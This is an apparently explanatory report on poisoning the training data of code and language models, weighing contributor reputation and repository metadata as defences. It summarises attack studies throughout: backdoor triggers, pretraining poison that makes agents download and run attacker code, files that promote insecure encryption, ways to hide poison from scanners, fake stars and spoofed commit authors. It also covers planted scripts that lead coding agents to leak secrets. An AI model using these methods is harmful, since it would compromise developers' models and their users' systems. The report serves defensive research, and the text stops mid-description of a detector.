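# Contributor Reputation and Repository Metadata as Defences Against Poisoned Training Data

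## How code and web pages reach a training set, and what is known about their authors

Developers train large language models on large collections of text and computer code, most of it taken from the public web. Much of the code comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. Anyone can open a GitHub account or put up a web page, so strangers write much of what a model learns from. This makes it possible for an attacker to poison the data by planting documents in a training set to change how the trained model behaves.

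One proposed defence considers a document's source as well as its content. Software security already has ways to judge who wrote a piece of code and how well it is maintained, including account age, past contributions, cryptographic signatures and automated security scores. Whether these signals could screen training data depends first on which of them exist for an ordinary file and which are still attached when the file reaches the people who assemble the data.

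### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred small Python projects. Nearly all of the code is ordinary, but one file in each project contains the comment "profile: heron" followed by code that opens network connections without certificate checks, which lets an eavesdropper pose as the server. A company then trains a model on a crawl that includes these projects. The model usually writes sound networking code, but it omits the checks when its input contains the comment "profile: heron".

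That hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the comment is its trigger. A file path or a pattern in the code can also be a trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor, because a tester would have to happen to use the trigger. A few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor. They can enter during pretraining, the first and very large training run on general text and code, or during fine-tuning, the later and smaller runs that shape the model for use.

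A related attack requires no training. A coding agent, which is a model that reads files and runs commands for a user, can encounter malicious text in a project while it works. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted scripts in 20 real repositories, either openly in a file the agent would use or deeper in the project with only a call to them in that file. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent 1,920 times, once for each combination of repository, planting method, task, wording and instructions, and counted an attack as successful when a secret left the test machine. Attacks succeeded in 45.5 percent of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests and in 8.6 percent when the user asked it to fix a bug.

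In that setting, new users are no longer at risk once a maintainer deletes the file. But a backdoor learned in training remains in the model wherever it is used, including on projects that never contained the planted file. Someone about to run an agent can also look up a project's current standing, but people assembling training data usually work from a snapshot that is months or years old.

### From repository to corpus

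The route from repository to training corpus is unusually well documented for The Stack, a series of open code datasets. The latest version, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, appeared in 2026 and reflects GitHub as it was in August 2025. Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

A programmer working on a Python file in a small public repository (the folder that holds a project) saves each change as a commit using Git, a version-control program. Each commit records the change, an author name, an email address, a date and a message.

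**Crawling.** Hugging Face built its download list from every repository named in GH Archive, which stores GitHub's public activity in hourly files, and every GitHub address known to Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. A single public event could put a new repository on the list. The crawler read each repository's page for facts such as its stars (users' bookmarks) and forks (users' copies), then downloaded one snapshot of the main branch's latest version. It did not collect the commit history, which holds authors' names, email addresses and signatures, so this information was lost at the first step. Forks needed at least five stars to qualify, but other repositories had no minimum.

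The previous version, *The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), similarly took only the latest commit of each repository's main branch from Software Heritage's copy of GitHub. Each file can still be traced to its source, because it carries permanent Software Heritage identifiers for its contents and revision, along with commit dates (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026).

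**Licence filtering.** A program called ScanCode reads files with names such as LICENSE or README and applies any licence it finds to the files in the same part of the project. The Stack v3 keeps only files with a permissive licence or no licence. An attacker can pass this filter by pasting in a standard permissive licence or by leaving the licence out.

**Deduplication.** The pipeline breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens, the small units of text that a model reads. For two files with sets of runs A and B, it estimates the Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and groups files that score 0.7 or more. Two files with 100 distinct runs each must share at least 83. The pipeline keeps one file from each group, preferring the one whose repository has the most stars, then the most forks, then a permissive licence, then the earliest creation date.

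This rule also gives some incidental protection against poisoning. If an attacker copies a file from a famous project and adds a few bad lines, the rule will probably keep the original and discard the altered copy. But many repositories have no stars, and an altered copy of a file from one of those would need only a single star to be kept instead. The rule does not stop a planted file written from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

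**Quality filtering.** The Stack v3 filters files by form, dropping those with very long lines, large blocks of encoded data or too few letters. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) instead used a large language model to grade about 222,000 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a smaller model to imitate the grades, and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of its GitHub files. Malicious code can pass such a test if it is tidy. Lozhkov and colleagues also ran an antivirus scanner over their data, which removed 59,442 files, or 0.009 percent. Such scanners look for signatures of known malware, and a poisoned training file can consist entirely of code or prose that contains none.

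Another model replaces names and email addresses inside the files with placeholders. Lozhkov and colleagues also trained on discussions of proposed changes, where they replaced usernames with numbered participant labels. Both measures protect privacy but also remove evidence of who wrote what. The training text for their model, StarCoder2, included the repository name and file paths only half the time. A more recent recipe, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), puts a repository name and path above every file but excludes that header from the loss, the error that training reduces, so the model receives the header as input without learning to produce it. Since the attacker chooses both the name and the path, either could still serve as a trigger.

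Some developers also train on material that a model has generated from repository code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on such material together with the original code, including code reviews, question-and-answer pairs, refactored versions and translations into other programming languages. An idea planted in the original code could survive this rewriting, but the generated text has no human author to look up.

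The training version of The Stack v3 contains files from 173 million of the 224 million crawled repositories, about 77 percent. Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

Web pages reach a training set by a similar route but come with fewer records. *Seed-Coder* started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, extracted the text, removed duplicates and trained a classifier to find pages related to code, which selected about 3 percent of the archive. A language model then scored those pages from 0 to 10. Documentation and shopping sites scored well because of their uniform layout, while forums scored badly despite useful content, so the developers corrected for the type of site. A web page has an address and a crawl date. It may name an author, but no central platform records who that person is or what else they have written.

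### Three kinds of metadata

Repository metadata means the facts about a code project other than its code. These facts are worth sorting by who vouches for them.

**Self-declared metadata** is whatever the author types in, such as the name, email address and date on a commit. Git lets users set the author and committer identity themselves, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, describe how an attacker exploits this. The attacker copies a victim's email address from the public log of any project the victim has worked on, enters it in Git's settings and uploads a commit. GitHub matches commits to accounts by email address alone, so it displays the victim's profile as the author. In 2021 attackers used the names of legitimate developers in this way to push malicious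 commits to the source code of PHP, a widely used programming language.

**Platform-recorded metadata** is data the hosting site logs itself, such as when an account opened, which account pushed a change, who starred a project, and whose pull requests (proposed changes) the maintainers merged. An attacker cannot simply type these in, but the records can still be misleading. For example, GitHub may accurately record that 500 accounts starred a project, but not that one person controls them all. Security researchers call this use of many accounts by one person a Sybil attack.

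Access to these logs has also narrowed. In January 2025 GitHub cut the event history that users can query from 90 days to 30, as it had announced in *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024). GitHub (2025) then scheduled the removal of some fields from the event feed for that October, though they remain available through its main interface. A developer who wants to know who pushed a file two years ago needs an outside archive such as GH Archive, which for recent events can hold no more detail than the feed supplies.

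**Signed metadata** carries a cryptographic signature, which ties a commit to a key that the signer controls. Changing the commit breaks the signature. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion commits. Most of these come from GitHub, which uses its own key to sign commits made through its web interface. Mockus found that key on commits under more than 30 million author names. Of 62.6 million distinct authors, 49.0 percent had no signed commits, 50.3 percent had only commits signed by a platform, and 0.74 percent had signed with a personal key. For most authors with signed commits, then, the signature is a platform record showing that GitHub handled the commit.

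Sharma and Kancherla examined 60 popular repositories, excluding commits made by bots or through the website. Of the remaining 399,520 commits, 9.65 percent had a valid signature. In security projects, 28.35 percent of commits were signed, compared with 2.55 percent in machine-learning projects.

The fields that accompany a file in The Stack v3 describe repositories and contain almost nothing about people.

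| Signal | Kind | Kept with the file in The Stack v3? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit author's name and email | Self-declared | No |
| Licence | Self-declared | Yes |
| Number of commits | Platform's count of self-declared entries | Yes |
| Stars, forks, repository creation date | Platform-recorded | Yes |
| Owner's account name | Platform-recorded | Yes, in the repository's path |
| Age and history of the owner's account | Platform-recorded | No |
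| Who pushed each change, and which pull requests maintainers merged | Platform-recorded | No |
| Commit signatures | Signed | No |

The dataset does keep the identifier of the commit each snapshot came from. A developer could use it to collect the missing facts from GitHub, if the repository still exists and nobody has rewritten its history.

### Three attackers

The newcomer publishes from new accounts with no history. This attacker needs nobody's permission and can open as many repositories as time and GitHub's controls allow. The attacker can also build some history by buying stars or letting the accounts age for a few months.

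An infiltrator earns trust in someone else's project by sending useful contributions until the maintainers accept a harmful one or grant permission to make changes directly. This takes patience, but the contribution history is genuine, and the infiltrator gains a place in a repository that a filter would likely keep.

An account thief takes over an account that already has a good reputation. The platform's records about the account are true, but they describe its original owner, not the thief. Zhu and colleagues list malicious pull requests and compromised accounts among the ways to plant files for coding agents to find, and an attacker could use the same access to target a future training set.

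### Three questions for every signal

Most of these signals come from software development rather than training-data filtering. Programmers look at stars and security scores when they choose a dependency, an outside package that their own software will rely on. Maintainers look at a contributor's record when they decide how closely to review a change. In both cases a person is judging one project or one contributor, can read the code, and loses little by turning down a good candidate. A developer filtering 224 million repositories has none of these advantages. Using reputation signals to defend against poisoned training data is still mostly a proposal.

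Code-model developers already use some repository metadata to select for quality. For the commits in its training data, *Seed-Coder* used only repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance activity. Lozhkov and colleagues kept only pull requests that reviewers had approved or maintainers had merged. Neither rule was designed to stop poisoning, so neither paper measures how much poisoned data its rule would exclude.

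Reputation signals differ in how much of the corpus they cover. Every repository has a star count, even if it is zero, but fewer than one author in a hundred has signed with a personal key. A rule that accepted only code with personal signatures would discard nearly all of the corpus, and one that only gave signed code extra credit would leave most of it unscreened.

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a filter separates malicious authors from honest ones. Recall is the share of poisoned items that the filter removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it removes by mistake. *Seed-Coder*'s thresholds left 140,000 repositories, less than 0.1 percent of the number crawled for The Stack v3. The two projects started from different collections, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much honest code a strict popularity rule would remove. Mockus found that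 99.52 percent of signers in a sample were classed as ordinary developers, compared with 94.37 percent of all authors. The other classes are bots, machine-generated names and similar entries, so the difference is weak evidence about malice.

Anyone can put a false name or date on a commit for free. A script can write hundreds of commits in an afternoon and date them across several years, so a requirement for 100 days of activity is only as reliable as the commit dates. Fake stars cost money, and a forger who needs an old account must either wait or buy one. Nobody can sign as someone else without that person's key, but anyone can create a new key for free, so valid signatures from an unknown key show only that the same keyholder made them. Mockus looked up 398 personal keys on a public key server and could retrieve 78, of which 39 listed an email address that matched the commit's author.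 A single break-in gives an account thief the account's age, followers and merged contributions.

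## The 250-document experiment and the 2026 agent backdoors

How strict a filter must be depends on how much poison an attacker has to get past it. Researchers used to measure that amount as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four attacks on models with up to 7 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1 percent of their pretraining data. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were fine-tuned into chatbots. A simple attack that made the model produce gibberish lasted even at 0.001 percent.

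If attackers need to control a fixed share of the training data, the largest models are the hardest to poison, because they train on the most data. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of them would have to plant 260 million.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

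Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

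Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up tag), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it chose gibberish because researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, whereas they can reliably measure a backdoor that inserts insecure code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

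The measure was perplexity, which is high when a model finds each next token hard to predict. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text has lower perplexity than random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was visibly degraded at that level.

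With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 100 documents the attack failed at every size, though the charts suggest it fell only slightly short in the larger models. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250, whether it trained on half the standard amount of clean data, the standard amount or double.

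The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack still worked when the share fell more than twentyfold, so the number of documents, rather than their share of the dataset, predicted success.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point, with 0.1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned documents. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

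### Fine-tuning and further clean training

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

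success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of examples in the dataset, β is the number of poisoned ones, and the success rate counts one attempt per prompt. By this formula, an attacker who wants a 50 percent success rate needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

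The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 percent, with one attempt per prompt, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

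Backdoors faded when training continued on clean data. In Pythia, the switch to German worked almost every time at first, then its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed of the decline varied with how the researchers had spread the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

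Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. After 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30 percent, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. Developers can prepare such examples for known kinds of misbehaviour, but an attacker can choose a kind that developers may not have anticipated.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives a commercial model's full training sequence. Anthropic also notes that larger models and more harmful behaviours remain untested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that an attack that produces gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

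### Backdoors in command-line agents

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. The backdoor affects a command-line agent, which works entirely through text commands. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one fixed command learned in training is enough for many different attacks.

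The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the open Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and in the main experiment the poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages. They fine-tuned it on about 144,000 examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted command-line tasks and received a reward for correct solutions.

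Hu and colleagues had another model write the poisoned documents in two forms, dialogues and prose. Each dialogue was a sample conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. An outside attacker cannot know which markup a developer will use to separate the speakers, so the researchers used 32 public formats and left out the one they would later use with their own models.

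In the prose version, each document stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. One was a commit message about a routine infrastructure fix that mentioned the command as an installation step. Others were written as changelogs, forum answers or manual pages on thousands of technical topics.

**Rare and ordinary triggers.** The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. Employees of that company would type such paths at work, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the training data was collected.

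The researchers tested each model on about 1,000 requests, with 32 attempts at each. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one attempt contained the command, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. The table shows this measure beside the success rate for a single attempt. All figures are percentages measured after the clean training and averaged over three training runs.

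| Model and poison style | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, 1 attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, prose | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion, prose | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion, prose | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 billion, dialogues | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The widely quoted figure of about 92 percent therefore depends on 32 attempts, though a command that appears in half of single attempts is still serious. The rare trigger was much weaker and worked on only a few requests. If its 1.8 percent chance per attempt had applied equally to every request, 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 44 percent of requests (1 − 0.982³²), but Hu and colleagues measured 10.5 percent. Results also varied between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged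 from 24.4 to 83.5 percent over 32 attempts.

Poison written as prose worked far better than poison written as dialogues, even though dialogues look more like what the agent later sees. Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach a way of responding, which clean conversations then overwrite. They suggest that prose instead teaches a belief about what a situation requires, and that ordinary fine-tuning contains nothing to correct it. The ordinary trigger worked just as well on file paths that were not in the poison, so the models had learned the general pattern.

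The backdoor was often hard to see before fine-tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter model with prose poison and the ordinary trigger, the average success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2 percent after pretraining to 92.0 percent after fine-tuning. It was 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the jump to the pretrained model not having learned the conversation format yet. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss most of the effect.

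### Where the two experiments agree and differ

Both experiments suggest that larger models are no better protected against poisoning. In the first, the same 250 documents worked on models of every size tested. In the second, models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, and the largest was the most vulnerable.

The two studies differ in how much poison a strong attack took. A share of 0.1 percent is about 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' short documents. They also tested smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model with prose poison and the rare trigger, training once per amount. Over 32 attempts, the success rate was 20.0 percent at the full amount, 0.8 percent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. The researchers attributed the slightly higher rate at the lowest amount to chance. The same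 requests without the trigger never produced the command, so the backdoor was present, but it worked in only 0.07 percent of single attempts.

Those 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 percent of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study contained almost as many tokens. A precise command is harder to learn than gibberish, and the agents also went through clean training that the earlier models did not. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these two factors matters more.

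Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five extra runs across all three model sizes, and the attack never succeeded. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they tested only 250 documents and the full amount, which gave success rates of 0 and 92.7 percent. The minimum number of documents needed for their strongest attack therefore lies between 250 and the full amount, which is 2,000 times larger.

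Their results also don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 attempts was 0.6 percent in a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8 percent in a 1.7-billion model trained on 40 billion, and 0.8 percent in the 4-billion model trained on 100 billion. These were single runs, and the differences follow no clear pattern. So far, the evidence that a near-constant number of documents is enough covers only simple behaviours such as producing gibberish, changing language or answering a request the model would otherwise refuse.

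### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) partly conflicts with Hu and colleagues. The team pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained planted claims favouring one company over a rival. With 0.1 percent poison, the 1.3-billion model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent, although the larger models had seen more poison in total. When the claims had no labels marking question and answer, the 1.3-billion model kept none of the effect.

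Hu and colleagues found the opposite about both size and plain prose, but differences between the experiments may explain this. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each comparison, while Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of varied documents. The planted preference also had no trigger. It affected ordinary questions, which clean fine-tuning covers, whereas clean data seldom pairs a particular company's file paths with any command.

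Later training can also disable a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the fine-tuning data gave the attack a success rate above 90 percent, but clean preference training then switched the backdoor off. That backdoor made responses more harmful, which preference training discourages. Hu and colleagues' preference training also concerned safe answers, but it did not address the planted command, and the attack's success rate hardly changed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) supports the reading that a backdoor is more likely to survive when later training does not discourage its behaviour. It links survival to the backdoor's initial strength and to how compatible clean training is with it.

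Clean training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to send questions to a server that the attacker controls. At first the models did so in at most 0.2 percent of responses. Because the server returned correct answers, clean reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour, and the rate rose to between 40 and 98 percent on the kinds of task used in training and 13 to 30 percent on new ones. The behaviour did not grow when the researchers poisoned only 2 percent of the fine-tuning data. Given these results, a developer cannot assume that clean training will remove the effects of poisoned data that a filter misses, or that a backdoor too weak to notice will stay weak.

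### What a filter has to catch

Poisoned documents can contain very little that a content filter would detect. Hu and colleagues' prose has no dialogue markup, and the version with the ordinary trigger contains no strange characters. The documents vary so much in subject and style that near-duplicate removal, as in The Stack v3, would probably miss most of them. Even searching for the harmful output can fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) taught models a hidden response that appeared nowhere in the training data, using less than 0.005 percent of the tokens.

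Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text before training removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. Rewriting would therefore be a reasonable defence against the gibberish used in the 250-document experiment, but a weaker one against false statements in normal prose.

A developer also cannot set a safe limit by judging documents one at a time. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied which poisoned fine-tuning examples they used but not how many. The attack's success rate, with one attempt per prompt, ranged from 3 to 80 percent. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was the relevant feature.

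Standard tests of the finished model do not reveal the problem either. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight benchmarks, and no score changed by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 percent for the clean model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general language quality worsens as the share of poisoned data grows, but they used larger shares than backdoor studies do and did not measure attack success.

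Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall. They recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before the commands run. Judging sources has an advantage because it does not depend on how innocent a document looks. But both teams inserted their poison directly into the training data, so the documents had no accounts, repositories or websites behind them, and neither experiment measures how well a reputation filter would work.

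The number 250 also refers only to documents that reach the training set, so an attacker may have to publish many more. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments across the web would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 of them through crawling and filtering. Using a code repository would be easier, because one repository can hold 250 files. A filter would then have to judge a single project correctly, and that project might have only one contributor. An attack that needs 500,000 documents would take 5,000 repositories at 100 files each, and so many projects would be harder to disguise as the work of unrelated people.

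## Poisoned code and fine-tuning datasets

Research on planted repositories began with autocomplete tools, which suggest how to finish a line of code as a programmer types. Developers trained these tools on thousands of public repositories, and each repository's owner could change its files. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers could make a tool recommend insecure code by changing files in repositories they controlled.

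### Planted repositories

The attacker in Schuster and colleagues' study can add files to repositories that developers use for training, but has no access to the training process or the finished tool. The attacker also cannot edit the victim's code, so the trigger has to be something that victims type themselves. The study targeted security decisions that programmers make, including which encryption mode to use and which protocol to use for a secure connection. For encryption, the attack promoted ECB, a weak mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. For secure connections, it promoted a protocol version with known flaws.

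The attacker makes the poisoned files by adding lines with the insecure choice to ordinary code. A targeted version affects only one company, project or developer. The attacker looks for text that appears near the top of most of the target's files and rarely elsewhere, such as a copyright notice or an author's name. The attacker then puts the insecure choice in files with that text and the secure choice in files without it, so the model learns to suggest insecure code only to the target. One to three such features were enough to identify most of the repositories in the test set.

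The researchers tested a system based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and Pythia, a completion system that Microsoft used in its Visual Studio editor. This Pythia is unrelated to the open model of the same name in the 250-document study. The abstract describes the poison as "a few specially-crafted files". The most detailed results are for a stronger attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model directly on those files. When untargeted, this attack raised the chance that ECB was the GPT-2 system's top suggestion from 0 to 100 percent. The targeted version raised it to 73 percent in the chosen repository, and it stayed near zero elsewhere. Attacks through the training data were weaker in principle, but they also almost always put the insecure option among the top five suggestions.

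Schuster and colleagues considered popularity a weak obstacle to attackers. Developers usually chose training repositories by their GitHub stars, and 600 stars were enough to rank among the top 5,000 Python projects. Any user can star any project, so an attacker could run a Sybil attack or pay one of several services that claimed to sell stars, forks and followers. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, put the price at about $2 a star, or about $1,200 for 600 stars. They note that several later code datasets, including The Stack, set no minimum number of stars.

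Planted code does not have to work, because nobody runs the files during training and a developer has no practical way to check whether millions of them do what they should. Schuster and colleagues kept their files syntactically valid Python, since syntax errors are easy to spot, but let the programs malfunction.

### Hiding the insecure code from scanners

These early attacks left the insecure code in plain view. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, can find and remove files that contain known insecure patterns. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with an attack on websites written in Python. The attack replaced a safe function for building web pages with an unsafe one, and a public rule for the scanner Semgrep found every poisoned file.

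They then designed two attacks that the scanner would miss. The attacker can place files in the code that a developer downloads for fine-tuning, but does not need to know the model's design.

The Covert attack puts the insecure code in a docstring, a block of text that describes what a function does. Scanners usually skip docstrings because the computer never runs them, but a language model learns from them as it does from any other text.

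TrojanPuzzle also leaves the most suspicious word out of the insecure call. Each planted copy replaces it with a random word that also appears earlier in the file. From many such copies, the model learns to repeat the earlier word in the insecure call. In a victim's file, the earlier word is the real one, so the model writes an insecure call that never appeared in full in its training data. This works only if the word occurs naturally in the victim's code. In the web example, it appeared in an import line in more than 98 percent of relevant files.

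The table shows results for a 350-million-parameter model whose fine-tuning set was 0.2 percent poisoned. An attack succeeded on a prompt if at least one of the model's suggestions was insecure. The figures are the percentages of prompts on which the attack succeeded, averaged over four kinds of vulnerability.

| Where the attacker put the insecure code | Success in 10 attempts | Success in 50 attempts |
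|---|---|---|
| In ordinary code | 41.9 | 56.9 |
| In a docstring (Covert) | 41.3 | 54.6 |
| In a docstring, with a key word missing (TrojanPuzzle) | 20.4 | 38.5 |

Moving the code into a docstring barely reduced the attack's success rate. A developer could still catch Covert by searching all text, including comments, for the insecure call. That search fails against TrojanPuzzle, but that attack's success rate at 10 attempts is about half as high.

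Rubel and colleagues later removed the need for a shared word. Their poisoned files teach the model a fixed relationship between pairs of words, based on the numerical vectors that represent them. The model can then turn one word in a company's licence notice into a different word that completes an insecure call. Most of the defences they tested had little effect. Fine-pruning was the exception. It removes parts of the network that clean inputs rarely use, then retrains the rest. Developers apply it to the finished model, so it does not help them decide which data to collect.

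### Choosing which files to poison

Most of these studies poisoned files picked at random. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could do better by choosing them deliberately. The attacker first trains a separate scoring model. For each candidate file, this model estimates how likely the attacker's chosen output is with the trigger present, and then with a harmless substitute in its place. A large difference means that the trigger, rather than something else in the file, makes that output more likely. The attacker poisons the files with the largest differences.

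On the task of deciding whether code contains a defect, the method beat every rival for all five kinds of trigger when 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned. With two kinds of inserted dead code, which has no effect when the program runs, the attack succeeded in 70.7 and 73.9 percent of tests, with one answer per test. These rates overstate the effect of poisoning, because there are only two possible answers and an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer in about 56 percent of tests. The method raised the rate by 14.0 and 18.1 percentage points over that model, while poisoning randomly chosen files raised it by 3.9 and 2.4.

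The attacker does not need to know much about the victim's model. The attack's success rate fell by at most 3.0 points when the victim's model had a different design from the scoring model. Performance on clean inputs stayed within one point of normal.

Reputation-based defences are weaker against a smaller set of poisoned files, because the attacker needs fewer repositories and accounts to publish it. Lee and colleagues point out that a smaller set also weakens detectors that look for statistical oddities, since those oddities are less visible when the poisoned share is smaller.

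### Detectors that read the code

One way to find poisoned code is to look for text that no programmer would normally write. A typical artificial trigger is an instruction to raise an error if the sine of a number equals −28. The sine of a real number is never below −1, so the instruction does nothing and looks out of place.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, turned this idea into a detector called DeTBadCode. It starts with a simple language model that predicts each token from the few before it, trained on a small sample of clean code. For a piece of code with tokens x₁ to x_N, the detector computes a measure closely related to perplexity:

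H = −Σ log P(xᵢ | the previous n − 1 tokens),

where n is the length of the token sequences that the model uses. A lower H means more natural code. DeTBadCode deletes tokens one at a time and records how far H falls. Deleting a token from an artificial trigger usually makes the rest more natural.

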